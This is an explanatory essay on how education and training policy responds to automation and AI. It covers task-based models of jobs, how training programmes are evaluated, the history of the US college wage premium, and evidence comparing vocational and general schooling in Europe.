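# Education and Skills Policy as a Response to Automation: What the Evidence Supports

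## How automation changes the value of skills, and how training is tested

Education and training are among the remedies governments most often propose for automation, the transfer of work from people to machines. The United States set up its first large federal training programme in 1962, originally to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation (Barnow and Smith, *Employment and Training Programs*, 2016). The reasoning has changed little since then: if a machine does what a person used to do, that person needs skills for the work that remains.

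Governments have tried three main ways of supplying those skills: keeping young people in education for longer, retraining adults who have lost a job, and subsidising courses for people still in work. All three depend on a guess about which skills employers will pay for in future. Their effects are also hard to measure, because people who take a course often do better afterwards for reasons unrelated to it.

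### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually analyze jobs as sets of tasks, because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, checks the ledger against the bank statement, works out why two totals disagree and explains the result to the business owner. This mix of tasks, called the job's task content, can change a good deal while the job title stays the same.

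Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave the approach its standard vocabulary. They called a task routine if machines can do it by "following explicit programmed rules", and named bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators among the people whose routine work computers had taken over. Their examples of nonroutine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. Machines now do both, so the boundary between routine and nonroutine moves over time, but the distinction worked well for the period they studied, 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s American workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on solving problems and dealing with people, and the shift was strongest in the industries that computerised fastest. It also appeared among workers with the same level of education, so the growing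 share of graduates can't fully explain it.

A new technology can take over tasks, create tasks that nobody did before, and make people more productive in the tasks they keep. For example, a lawyer does better research with a searchable database than with a card index. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call taking over tasks displacement and creating new ones reinstatement. They attribute the slow growth of American employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and sluggish productivity.

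About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026). *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such new work tends to reward new and scarce knowledge. The difficulty for training policy is that the new jobs usually go to people other than those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became computer programmers.

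### Why the same automation can raise or lower pay

Automating the same number of a bookkeeper's tasks could raise or lower her pay, depending on which tasks are left. Suppose software does half of her tasks. If it does the data entry and arithmetic, she is left with the discrepancies and the difficult judgements about how to record a transaction. Few people can do that work, and those who can now have more time for it, so her pay could rise. If the software instead finds the discrepancies and makes the judgements, she is left to scan receipts and answer the telephone. Almost anyone can do that, so more people apply and the wage falls.

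Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, built this into a formal model. Each task has a number between 0 and 1 for the expertise it requires, and each worker has a number for the expertise she has. She can do only the tasks at or below her own number. Jobs also include generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and which the model assumes are never automated. A worker must do every task in her job that a machine does not.

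Suppose machines can now do every task up to 0.4. A job whose hardest task is at 0.7 loses its easier work but is still open only to people at 0.7 or above. They get more done, and their wages rise. A job whose hardest task was at 0.35 has only generic work left. Anyone can now do it, so more people enter and pay falls to the level of other jobs that anyone can do. Wages and employment therefore move in opposite directions, contrary to what most people expect of automation.

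Two clerical occupations show how the effect of automation depends on whether it replaces the easy or the hard part of a job. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Both groups had done a lot of routine work, but it was the easy part of the bookkeepers' job and the hard part of the stock clerks', whose tracking and pricing were taken over by scanners and inventory systems.

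Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored the expertise of a task by its vocabulary, assuming that rare words specific to one field indicate specialist knowledge. The method is imperfect. Among managers, for example, the better-paid occupations tend to get lower scores, probably because descriptions of executive jobs are full of vague phrases like "improve efficiency". A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation demanded was associated with wages about 18% higher. The number of tasks mattered separately from expertise, and occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs.

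The evidence on wages is stronger than the evidence on employment. Across all the occupations, employment tended to fall where the demand for expertise rose. In their closest approach to a test of cause and effect, Autor and Thompson used only the routine tasks present in 1977 to predict later changes. In that test, wages moved as the model implies, but employment showed no clear pattern. A pattern appeared only after they excluded four occupations in which jobs had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. This omission matters for retraining because people who lose such jobs are the ones it is meant to help. Autor and Thompson also concede that bookkeeping jobs may instead have declined because each clerk gets through more work, while businesses need only so much bookkeeping.

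Half a million bookkeeping jobs disappeared, and part of the rise in the average wage may reflect better-qualified people replacing those who left. The data are too imprecise to separate this from higher pay for those who stayed, so the higher average doesn't show that the bookkeepers of 1980 were paid more.

### What "exposed to AI" means

The same caution applies to figures on AI exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most common measure counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without any loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could achieve this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software or image recognition, and 0 otherwise. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses these scores and weights each task by the time it takes up. A bookkeeper who spends 40% of her time on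 tasks that score 1, 20% on tasks that score 0.5 and the rest on tasks that score 0 has an exposure of 0.5.

This does not mean that half of her job will vanish or that her pay will fall. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) warns, among other things, that its ratings do not forecast employment or wages and do not separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that assists one.

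Early research on AI gives the expertise account partial support. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, but wages rose where AI took over the less skilled parts of the work, which fits the account. The employment result fits less well. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of measures of AI exposure, reports that the same research found job losses where AI removed the expert tasks, whereas the account predicts that newcomers would enter those occupations. Two and a half years may be too short for that to happen.

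The amount of exposure also seems to matter. In the model of task-specific skills in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026), the average worker gains at moderate exposure and loses at high exposure, with wide differences between people in the same occupation. A government that retrained every exposed worker would therefore move some people out of jobs that were about to pay them more. Autor and Thompson explicitly warn against this mistake.

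### Why training may need public money

Private parties often pay for training without help from the state. Barnow and Smith cite an estimate that private spending on training in the United States may be ten times public spending. The case for a subsidy depends on what training private parties don't fund. To identify it, it helps to separate general skills from specific ones, a distinction that the economist Gary Becker made familiar in the 1960s.

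Specific skills are useful to one firm or occupation, while general skills are useful to many. An employer has good reason to teach staff its own stock system, because they cannot use that knowledge at a competitor. But if it pays for a spreadsheet course, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the trained worker slightly more and hire her away. Firms that fear such poaching will teach fewer general skills than their industry could use.

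Workers could pay for general skills themselves, since they keep those skills when they change jobs. Some do, and apprentices in effect pay by accepting low wages. But students have to pay for a course when they are earning least, and a bank cannot repossess a skill if the borrower defaults. Barnow and Smith count poor access to capital among the main arguments for public training, especially for poor people. They also cite poor information, since few people know what an occupation will pay in five years, and a government can gather such facts once and spread the cost over everyone who uses them. Another argument is fairness, because a society that gains from new technology or freer trade may owe something to the people who lose by it. These arguments support some public role, but they do not show that the state should pay for most training or run any of it. Barnow and Smith also remark that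 the theory would benefit from a firmer empirical foundation.

These arguments apply differently to the three kinds of policy. Schooling teaches mostly general skills, years before anyone knows which tasks machines will take over. Displaced workers, meaning people who lose a settled job because the work has gone, have often lost the value of specific skills built up over decades and have no employer to pay for new ones. Courses are easier to arrange for people still in work because they have an employer, but a subsidy may pay for training that the firm would have bought anyway.

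### How to tell whether a course worked

Training providers often publish the share of their graduates who found work, or how much more they earn than before. Neither number measures the effect of the training, because people choose to enrol, and those who do may be more determined, healthier or better organised than those who don't. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, gives the example of willingness to take initiative, which would help someone find a job with or without a certificate. Many providers also select their applicants. Selection bias occurs when an evaluator credits the course with differences that existed before it began.

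Comparing trainees' earnings before and after a course can also mislead. People tend to enrol after something has gone wrong, so their earnings often fall shortly before the course begins. Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s. For example, a hypothetical machinist earns $40,000 a year, loses his job, makes only $22,000 in the year he enrols, and earns $36,000 two years later. His earnings have risen by $14,000 since he enrolled, but if former colleagues who never trained have recovered to $35,000 in the same period, the course raised his earnings by only $1,000.

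The evaluator needs to estimate how the trainees would have fared without the course. The most reliable method is random assignment. A programme with more applicants than places draws lots, and the applicants who are not drawn form the comparison group. Because chance alone decides who gets an offer, with enough people the two groups will be alike in motivation, health and everything else, including traits that nobody recorded.

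Where a lottery is impossible, a rule or an accident sometimes creates similarly comparable groups. If a law raises the school-leaving age for children born after a certain date, those born just before and just after it differ in little except their schooling. Economists call such cases natural experiments. They can be very convincing, but their results apply only to the people the rule affected. A reform that kept reluctant 15-year-olds in school for another year is weak evidence about the value of a university degree.

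The third method is the matched comparison. In a hypothetical example from Jacobs, 10,000 middle-aged men from rural districts take part in retraining, and the researcher compares them with men who have the same characteristics but did not take part. The method is inexpensive and uses existing records, but it can't adjust for differences those records leave out. Barnow and Smith note that researchers in the United States have occasionally run experiments but have more often adjusted for recorded characteristics, the most important being past employment and earnings. Even a good earnings history can mislead. On last year's figures, a man whose pay has just collapsed may look identical to one who has always earned little, yet the first would probably have recovered without any help.

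Random assignment brings a complication of its own, because a programme can offer people a place but cannot make them come. The effect of the offer is the difference between everyone who received one and a comparable group who did not, whether or not they attended. (Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect.) Suppose that 60% of those with an offer attend, and that the whole offered group goes on to earn $600 a year more, on average, than the comparison group. For every 100 offers that makes $60,000. If the offer changed nothing for the 40 people who stayed away, the entire sum belongs to the 60 who came, and the gain per attender is $1,000:

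$600 ÷ 0.60 = $1,000

The $1,000 estimate is too high if the offer came with careers advice that also helped people who then skipped the course. It also assumes that nobody in the comparison group found similar training elsewhere. If 20% of them did, the offer raised attendance by only 40 percentage points, and the gain per additional attender is $600 ÷ 0.40, or $1,500. A finance ministry will care mostly about the $600, because it can only offer training, while somebody deciding whether to attend will want to know the gain per additional attender.

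The results of a study can also depend on when it measures earnings. Trainees give up earnings and put off their job search while they are in class, a cost known as lock-in. A study that ends soon after the course will count this cost but miss most of the benefit. A later study may find that the effect has shrunk, which is known as fade-out, for instance because the comparison group has caught up or the skill has gone out of date. Suppose a course costs a trainee $12,000 in lost wages and then raises her pay by $3,000 a year. If the gain lasts, she breaks even after four years. But if it halves each year, it will never add up to more than $6,000, and she would have done better to keep looking for work.

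Crowding out is harder to detect. A trainee may take a job that another worker would otherwise have had, so the course changes who holds the job but not how many jobs there are. Jacobs raises this possibility even for programmes with good results. Assigning training places by lottery does not remove this source of error and can make it larger. If the displaced worker is in the comparison group, the evaluator counts the same job twice, as a gain for the trainees and a loss for the comparison group. To detect crowding out, researchers have to compare whole towns or regions that have many training places with others that have few, but governments seldom allocate places in a way that allows this.

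## The expansion of schooling in the United States

In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) calculate that Americans born in 1876 had an average of 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, while those born in 1951 had 13.2. Factories, office machines and the first computers changed most people's work in those decades, yet for much of the time the pay gap between more and less educated workers narrowed. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz (2007) explain this as the result of a race in which new technology raises employers' demand for educated workers while schools and colleges raise the supply. The skill premium, the percentage by which more educated workers out-earn less educated ones, falls when supply grows faster than demand and rises when demand grows faster.

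### Mass high school, then mass college

Around 1900, office clerks earned far more than production workers. Large factories and firms needed more clerks every year, but few young people could get to a high school. As late as 1915, most workers had eight years of schooling or fewer. The economist Paul Douglas later called the clerks of the 1890s "something of a non-competing group", because hardly anyone else could apply for their jobs.

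Around 1910, communities across the country began to provide high schools for most of their children, a change known as the high school movement. By 1940 the typical young American finished high school. Between 1915 and 1940 the ratio of workers with a diploma to workers without one grew by about 5.5% a year. The wage premium for a diploma fell sharply between 1915 and 1950 and was still far below its 1915 level at the end of the century.

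Office machines might also explain that collapse, if they took over the skilled part of clerical work. Douglas suspected this, and also pointed to the fall in immigration, which made unskilled labour scarcer. Goldin and Katz tested the office-machine explanation by comparing white-collar occupations. Pay fell almost as much where technology had changed little as where it had changed a lot, so the machines can't have been the main cause.

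College came next, and from 1939 to 1979 the supply of college-educated workers relative to other workers grew by about 3.1% a year before slowing. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) finds that Americans born in 1993 had only 1.1 years more schooling than those born in 1951. It also finds that growth after 1980 shifted towards community colleges, for-profit colleges and less selective public institutions, which had fewer resources than the universities behind the earlier expansion.

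### The race as a formula

Autor and colleagues sort workers into college and high school groups, and split those with some college evenly between the two. They then assume that employers pay each worker what the last worker of that kind adds to output. This gives

ln(college wage ÷ high school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(college workers ÷ high school workers)]

The left-hand side is the premium in logarithms. D is the relative demand for college workers, and σ (sigma) measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. When σ is large, a small change in relative pay makes employers switch, so extra graduates barely change wages. Autor and colleagues estimate σ at 1.62 for 1914 to 2017. Other estimates mostly lie between 1 and 2.5.

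If high school graduates earn $20 an hour and college graduates earn $36.44, the college premium is 82%, or 60 log points. (A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, close to 1% when the change is small.) If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, σ, is 1.6, and the relative supply of college workers rises by 10 log points while demand stays the same, the premium falls by 10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 log points, to 53.75 log points, or about 71%. If demand also rises by 10 log points, the premium does not change.

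The formula gives only the ratio of the two wages, but the underlying model also gives the change in each. If each group receives half of all pay, college wages fall by about 3% to $35.32 an hour, and high school wages rise by about 3% to $20.63. People who go to college because of the expansion see their hourly wage rise from $20 to $35.32, not counting the cost of the degree. Those who still don't go gain 63 cents an hour because workers with their education have become scarcer. People who would have graduated from college anyway lose $1.12 an hour.

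An expansion of schooling can help people who never enrol. A comparison of graduates with non-graduates would miss this benefit. It would show only a smaller gap between the two groups, which could be mistaken for evidence that college had become less useful.

### The premium since 1914

Autor and colleagues applied the formula to a century of American data. The figures below are average annual changes in log points, with demand calculated at σ = 1.62.

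| Period | Relative supply | Implied relative demand | College premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The supply of college-educated workers grew faster than demand for them until 1959, and for the next twenty years the two grew almost equally fast. After 1979 demand grew faster than supply, and the college wage premium rose from 49% in 1979 to 96% in 2017. In the model, slower growth of supply accounts for 62% of the turnaround in the premium between 1939–1979 and 1979–2017. Faster growth of demand, the part that computers could explain, accounts for only 38%.

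Goldin and Katz calculate that the college wage premium would have fallen slightly from 1980 to 2005 if the relative supply of college workers had kept growing as fast as it had in the previous two decades. Instead, supply growth slowed from 3.77% a year to 2%, and the premium rose by 0.9% a year. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.64, the missing 1.77 points of supply growth would have reduced the premium's annual growth by about 1.1 points.

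The size of the premium depends heavily on which groups one compares. The 96% figure includes people with postgraduate degrees, whose advantage has grown fastest. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) reports figures from San Francisco Fed economists that compare people who stopped at a bachelor's degree with people who stopped at high school. On that measure, the premium was 39% in 1980, 79% in 2000 and slightly lower in 2023.

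### How far to trust the demand figures

The demand column in the table is calculated rather than observed, as the number that balances the formula given the wages, the supplies and an assumed σ. It therefore includes the effect of anything other than supply that changes relative pay, whether or not it is related to technology. In the 1940s, for example, strong unions and wartime wage policy held down the premium, by about 14 log points in 1949 according to Goldin and Katz. In the late 1970s many unions had contracts that tied wages to inflation, which again favoured workers without degrees.

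The acceleration of demand also depends on the choice of σ, which economists know only roughly, while the slowdown in supply is a measured fact. With σ at 1, the bottom of the usual range, the table's wages and supplies imply that demand grew by 3.6 log points a year in 1959–1979 and 3.5 in 1979–1999, which would mean that demand did not accelerate when computers arrived. With σ at 2.5, demand growth rises from 3.7 to 5.3 log points a year.

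Independent evidence supports technology as one force behind the demand for graduates. Employers hired a larger share of graduates within the same industries, and even within the same firms, while graduates were becoming more expensive. If demand had stayed the same, we would expect them to have hired a smaller share. Katz also cites natural experiments, such as the spread of broadband in Norway, and studies linking investment in computers to a more skilled workforce. This evidence can't establish how much of each number in the table technology explains.

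The model's close fit to past data is weaker evidence than it appears, because Autor and colleagues improved the fit by letting the trend in demand change in 1959 and again in 1992. The model has done worse with later years, and Katz finds that it predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than workers received. *Labor Day 2025 The Great Crash of the Economists* (2025), a polemic from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, goes too far in counting the nearly flat premium since 2000 against the whole technology explanation, since the formula allows for a flat premium whenever supply and demand grow equally fast. But the theory does need some other test, because it can be made to fit any outcome by revising the trend in demand, which is not observed.

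### Whether schooling itself raises pay

The formula also depends on the assumption that a degree makes people more productive. Part of the premium could instead be selection bias, and natural experiments help to separate that bias from the effect of the degree itself.

Angrist and Krueger (1991), in *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, used the fact that American pupils could leave school once they reached a certain age. Children born early in the year started school slightly older, so they reached that age with less schooling. As adults they earned a little less, and the implied return to a year of school was about as large as in ordinary comparisons between people with more and less schooling. However, the differences in schooling were tiny, and later critics found that season of birth also varies with family background.

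Stephens and Yang (2014), in *Compulsory Education and the Benefits of Schooling*, showed that state laws on the school-leaving age offer a more fragile test of schooling's effects than they seem to. States that tightened their laws were often improving their schools in other ways. When Stephens and Yang allowed trends to differ by region, the estimated effects on wages lost statistical significance and often changed sign. This makes it hard to credit the early twentieth-century expansion with a precise return per year of school.

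The evidence on college is firmer. Zimmerman (2014), in *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students*, compared applicants just above and just below the grade cutoff at a large public university in Florida. Admission raised earnings by 22% between 8 and 14 years after high school. Ost, Pan and Webber (2018), in *The Returns to College Persistence for Marginal Students*, studied universities that dismiss students whose grades fall below a fixed average. Within eight years, students who narrowly avoided dismissal had recovered the cost of staying.

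Students near a cut-off are roughly the people a larger college system would admit, so these results are directly relevant to expansion. They do not apply in full, because admitting a million more students would lower the wages of other graduates, as in the worked example, while admitting one more in Florida does not.

### Why the premium stopped rising

The college wage premium grew fastest before 2000. Since then it has risen slowly or not at all, depending on the measure, and Katz finds it flat from 2015. Inflation-adjusted median earnings show a similar pattern. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *25 years of flat wages* (2026), a blog post based on official data, puts median weekly earnings at $1,587 in 2000 and $1,580 in 2025 for people with only a bachelor's degree, and at $968 and $980 for high school graduates. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 64% to 61%.

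Most explanations for the slower growth of the college wage premium since the 1980s focus on demand for graduates, because growth in their supply does not readily account for it. The share of the labour force with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 31% in 2000 to 45% in January 2025. But supply was also growing in the 1980s, when the premium soared, and it has not grown faster since.

In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue that demand for cognitive work, the analysis and decision-making that graduates typically do, rose until about 2000 and then fell. They treat a new technology as an investment. Firms need many skilled people to design systems while they are installing computers and reorganising around them, but only enough to maintain the systems once they are in place. In their account, graduates who can't find cognitive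 jobs take less skilled ones, such as clerical and sales work, and push less educated workers into still worse jobs or out of work altogether. The wage gap between graduates and other workers can stay flat while this happens, because both groups become worse off.

If they are right, sending more people to college after 2000 helped graduates less than the premium suggests, and may have hurt workers with less education. In the table, however, implied demand still grew after 1999, at about half its earlier rate. That estimate assumes a constant σ. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) lets both σ and the demand trend change over time, and finds that demand turned down shortly after 2000. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore strong, but the finding of an outright decline depends on the choice of model.

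Bengali and colleagues also found that college and high school workers have become easier to substitute for one another. Their estimate of σ is about 2.5 for 1961–1996 and 6 for 1997–2023. A model fitted to the earlier years overpredicts the 2023 premium by about 25 log points. McKay suggests that substitution became easier because familiarity with computers, once largely confined to graduates, has spread to nearly everyone. The change means that expanding college education reduces inequality less than it used to. A 10 log-point rise in the supply of graduates lowers the premium by 4 log points when σ is 2.5, but by less than 2 when σ is 6. People who don't go to college also gain correspondingly less as their labour becomes scarcer.

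Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an account close to that of Beaudry, Green and Sand. Using texts that describe new technologies, they find that a technology needs highly skilled workers at first and fewer of them as it ages. New technologies appeared faster from the 1970s, but the pace tapered off in the 2000s. Their model produces a 32% rise in the college premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s.

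Other economists doubt that the demand for skill weakened so generally. Katz cites research by David Deming in which jobs that combine analysis with social skills kept growing in number and pay, so the weakness may be confined to analytical work that people do alone. Vogel, in *The Race Between Education Technology and the Minimum Wage*, finds that minimum wages have a small effect on the premium at first and a much larger one over time. Accounting for them reduces the estimated slowdown in demand since the 1990s. Averages may also hide differences among graduates. Goldin and Katz noted in 2007 that graduates of selective colleges and people with higher degrees were still doing extremely well, while other graduates were not.

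### The fall since 2022

More recently, the college wage premium has fallen sharply. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that it fell from 87% in 2022 to 78% in 2026 (from 0.626 to 0.575 in logs), in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). They compare everyone who has at least a bachelor's degree with everyone who doesn't, so their levels do not match the earlier ones. They find the first sustained fall in the relative demand for college workers since their series began in 1914. Over the same four years, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2% after inflation, while other workers' pay rose by 3.3%, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026).

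They attribute roughly 28% of the drop to AI. Full AI exposure in an occupation, compared with none, was associated with wages 0.086 log units lower by 2026. Average exposure was 0.473 in college workers' jobs and 0.302 in other workers' jobs, a difference of 0.171. Multiplying that difference by 0.086 gives about 0.015, out of a total fall of 0.051.

The paper rightly calls this result noncausal, since anything else that held back white-collar pay after 2022 would look the same in its data. The decline also partly reflects how well less educated workers did in the tight labour market after the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023) traced the early decline to faster pay growth among high school graduates. Bengali and colleagues, who use weekly instead of hourly pay, found that the gap rose slightly up to 2023. Because the premium had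 stalled long before ChatGPT, AI can account for at most the recent drop, and by the noncausal estimate for less than a third of it.

### Schooling for a generation and for a displaced adult

The American expansion worked by replacing one generation of workers with a better educated one. The high schools of 1910 taught teenagers, so experienced clerks faced more competition without getting any more schooling themselves, though labourers of the same age may have gained as fewer young people entered unskilled work. The record is good evidence that schooling for the young can hold down the wage premium for education when the supply of educated workers grows fast enough, and that people who never went back to school can also benefit.

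The Florida study is poor evidence on whether a bookkeeper who loses her job at 45 should take a degree, because its students were about 18 and had a whole career ahead of them. Deming followed American workers to the age of 60 and found that the college premium grows from 27% at 25 to 60% at 55, a result that *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) takes as its starting point. The premium grows because graduates move into professional jobs, where experience raises pay more. A bookkeeper who graduates at 49 lacks the 25 years of professional experience that someone who graduated young would have, and she has fewer than 20 working years left to recover four years of lost wages.

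## Apprenticeship or general schooling in Germany and other countries

American high schools and colleges taught mostly general skills, whereas Germany relies much more on training for particular occupations. German apprentices typically work at a firm three or four days a week and spend the rest at a vocational school. Their training usually lasts three years, and national rules set what they must learn. Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage calculate in *Expertise at Work* (2025) that people with vocational training made up 70% of the German workforce between 1975 and 2021, and university graduates 12%.

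An apprenticeship gives a school-leaver skills that employers want straight away, but a machine may later do exactly the work she trained for. If so, a country that trains its teenagers for specific occupations makes it easier for them to start work but leaves them with worse prospects at 50.

The worry draws on a 1966 argument by the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps that education pays best where technology keeps changing, because educated people are quicker to understand a new method and judge whether it is worth adopting. A well-educated farmer, for example, will try a profitable new seed before his less educated neighbours do. In 1975 Theodore Schultz extended the argument to economic change of any kind. He thought education helps people notice when a shift in prices or techniques means their old habits no longer work, and adjust.

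Neither argument settles the choice between academic and vocational schools. A machinist who understands metal may cope with a new machine tool better than someone who studied literature. Preferring academic schools requires assuming that general schooling makes people more adaptable than occupational training does.

### Employment over a working life

In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption with a mid-1990s survey of adults. They concentrated on 11 countries with large vocational systems, including Germany, Poland, Finland and the Netherlands. They left out women because women's employment had changed too much between generations for a fair comparison of age groups. All the men had finished secondary school, and some had gone further. The researchers classed a man's education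 as general if his last programme was academic and as vocational if it prepared him for a trade or business.

Comparing the two groups' employment directly would invite selection bias, since different people choose each kind of school. Hanushek and colleagues instead measured how the gap between the groups changes with age. If each kind of school attracted the same sort of people in every generation, any change in the gap should come from the education itself. In their simplest estimate, the employment rate of men with a general education minus that of men with a vocational one, in percentage points, is

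gap = −6.9 + 2.1 × (age − 16) ÷ 10

At 26, men with a general education are 4.8 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with vocational training. The gap closes at 49, and by 60 men with a general education are 2.3 points more likely to have one. The table compares this estimate with three others. The age of reversal in the third row and the rate per decade in the last row were calculated from the published figures.

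| Estimate | Vocational lead at 16 (points) | Lead lost per decade (points) | Age at reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 countries, simplest version | 6.9 | 2.1 | 49 |
| Allowing for each man's literacy score | 7.2 | 1.9 | 54 |
| Also allowing for the size and average literacy of each group | 9.5 | 2.2 | 59 |
| Germany in 2006, without jobs that involve a lot of standing | 13.6 | 5.1 | 43 |

The vocational lead shrinks at a similar rate in every version for the 11 countries, but the age at which it disappears is much less certain. Hanushek and colleagues prefer the version in the third row, in which general education has hardly any advantage before retirement. The trade-off is much sharper in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, the three countries where apprenticeships are most common.

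The vocational advantage reverses earlier in pay than in employment. In the German data, men with a general education start to earn more than men with a vocational education at around 30. Over a whole working life, with later earnings discounted at 3% a year, they earn 24% more in Germany and 6% more in Denmark, but in Switzerland the vocational group earns 8% more. Hanushek and colleagues suggest that general education paid less in Switzerland because the Swiss economy grew half as fast as the other two, so workers had less change to cope with. This explanation would fit Nelson and Phelps, but three countries are too few to test it. The lifetime figures also depend on the early vocational lead, which may partly reflect the kind of people who choose vocational schools.

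### Whether older workers are a guide to younger ones

This method assumes that men of 60 show what will happen to men of 25. But a man with a general education who was 60 in 1995 left school in the early 1950s, when academic schools may have been more selective, so he may be abler than later academic pupils. In the survey, men with a general education had a larger literacy lead in the older generations, which is some sign of this. The difference in ability seems to explain little of the pattern, since allowing for literacy only reduced the change per decade from 2.1 to 1.9 points. Changes in the courses are harder to rule out, as Hanushek and colleagues concede. If vocational schools taught less mathematics in the 1950s than they do now, today's apprentices may keep their jobs for longer than their grandfathers did.

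Older men with vocational training might also stop working because their bodies wear out or because they want to retire. Physical strain is an unlikely explanation, because the German pattern held within 88 occupational groups and when jobs involving heavy lifting were excluded. Retirement is harder to rule out, because the result for the 11 countries was no longer statistically significant when Hanushek and colleagues counted only men who had a job or were looking for one. They consider this test too strict because it leaves out the many older Germans who lost their jobs and moved from unemployment into early retirement.

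They therefore also studied Austrian men who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed in the 1980s, and so had not chosen to leave. Compared with similar men whose workplaces stayed open, manual workers under 50 fared better than white-collar workers, and those over 50 fared worse. This only weakly supports the trade-off. The records did not include education, so white-collar work stood in for general schooling, although only 13% of white-collar workers had a general education by the strictest definition. Manual and white-collar workers over 50 also did equally badly when measured by the absolute fall in their chance of having a job.

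### Admission cut-offs and reforms in the Nordic countries

Finland offers a better test of the early years. Finnish pupils apply to upper secondary schools through a central system, ranking up to five programmes, and about 47% of 17-year-olds attend vocational ones (Silliman and Virtanen, 2019, *Labor market returns to vocational secondary education*). The final version of the study (Silliman and Virtanen, 2022) compares nearly identical applicants who entered different tracks because of admission cut-offs.

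In a working paper, Silliman and Virtanen (2019) find that admission to the vocational track raised annual income by 7% at age 31. The gain lasted at least until the mid-thirties, and they calculate that it is unlikely to become a loss before retirement. The gain was larger for applicants who had said they preferred vocational education. The vocational track did not lead more people into jobs thought to be at risk from automation or offshoring.

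The Finnish study follows people only to their mid-thirties, so it can't rule out a later disadvantage from vocational schooling, whose employment advantage in the 11 countries reverses around age 50 or later. But its results are evidence against the idea that general schooling pays better from about age 30, as it seems to in Germany, at least for pupils on the borderline between the two tracks. Pupils who would easily get into an academic school and then go to university may be better off doing so.

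A government can also keep the vocational track and add more general education to it, as Sweden did in the 1990s. Sweden first piloted the change in some municipalities, extending vocational programmes from two years to three, according to *Is longer education a substitute for job search through social contacts?* (2021). Hall (2016), in *Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?*, found no evidence that students from the longer programmes came through the recession of 2008–2010 better than others, as would be expected if general education makes people more adaptable. Among students with poor grades, the longer programmes seem to have increased the risk of unemployment. Hall thinks this is probably because more of them dropped out.

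Norway's experience suggests that general lessons help only when they lead to further education. In 1994 Norway added compulsory mathematics, science and social science to its vocational programmes. In 2014 it gave everyone who completed one of these programmes the right to an extra school year that qualifies them for university. *Business Cycles and School-to-Work Transitions for Vocational Students* (Salvanes and Skålholt, 2026) measures how much young people's earnings suffered when they finished their training in a year of high local unemployment. The extra lessons alone made no meaningful difference to this loss. After 2014, many went on to higher education when jobs were scarce, and the loss of earnings over the first six years was less than half what it had been before 1994. Other parts of Norwegian education also changed over these decades, so the reform may not account for all of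 the improvement.

Further learning may also explain part of the trade-off in the 11 countries. In the year before the survey, 37% of men with a general education had taken some job-related training, compared with 30% of men with a vocational education. In the apprenticeship countries, this difference grew with age. General schooling may help people more by making it easier to learn something new later than by making them adaptable. Hanushek and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

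### Machinists who trained before the computer

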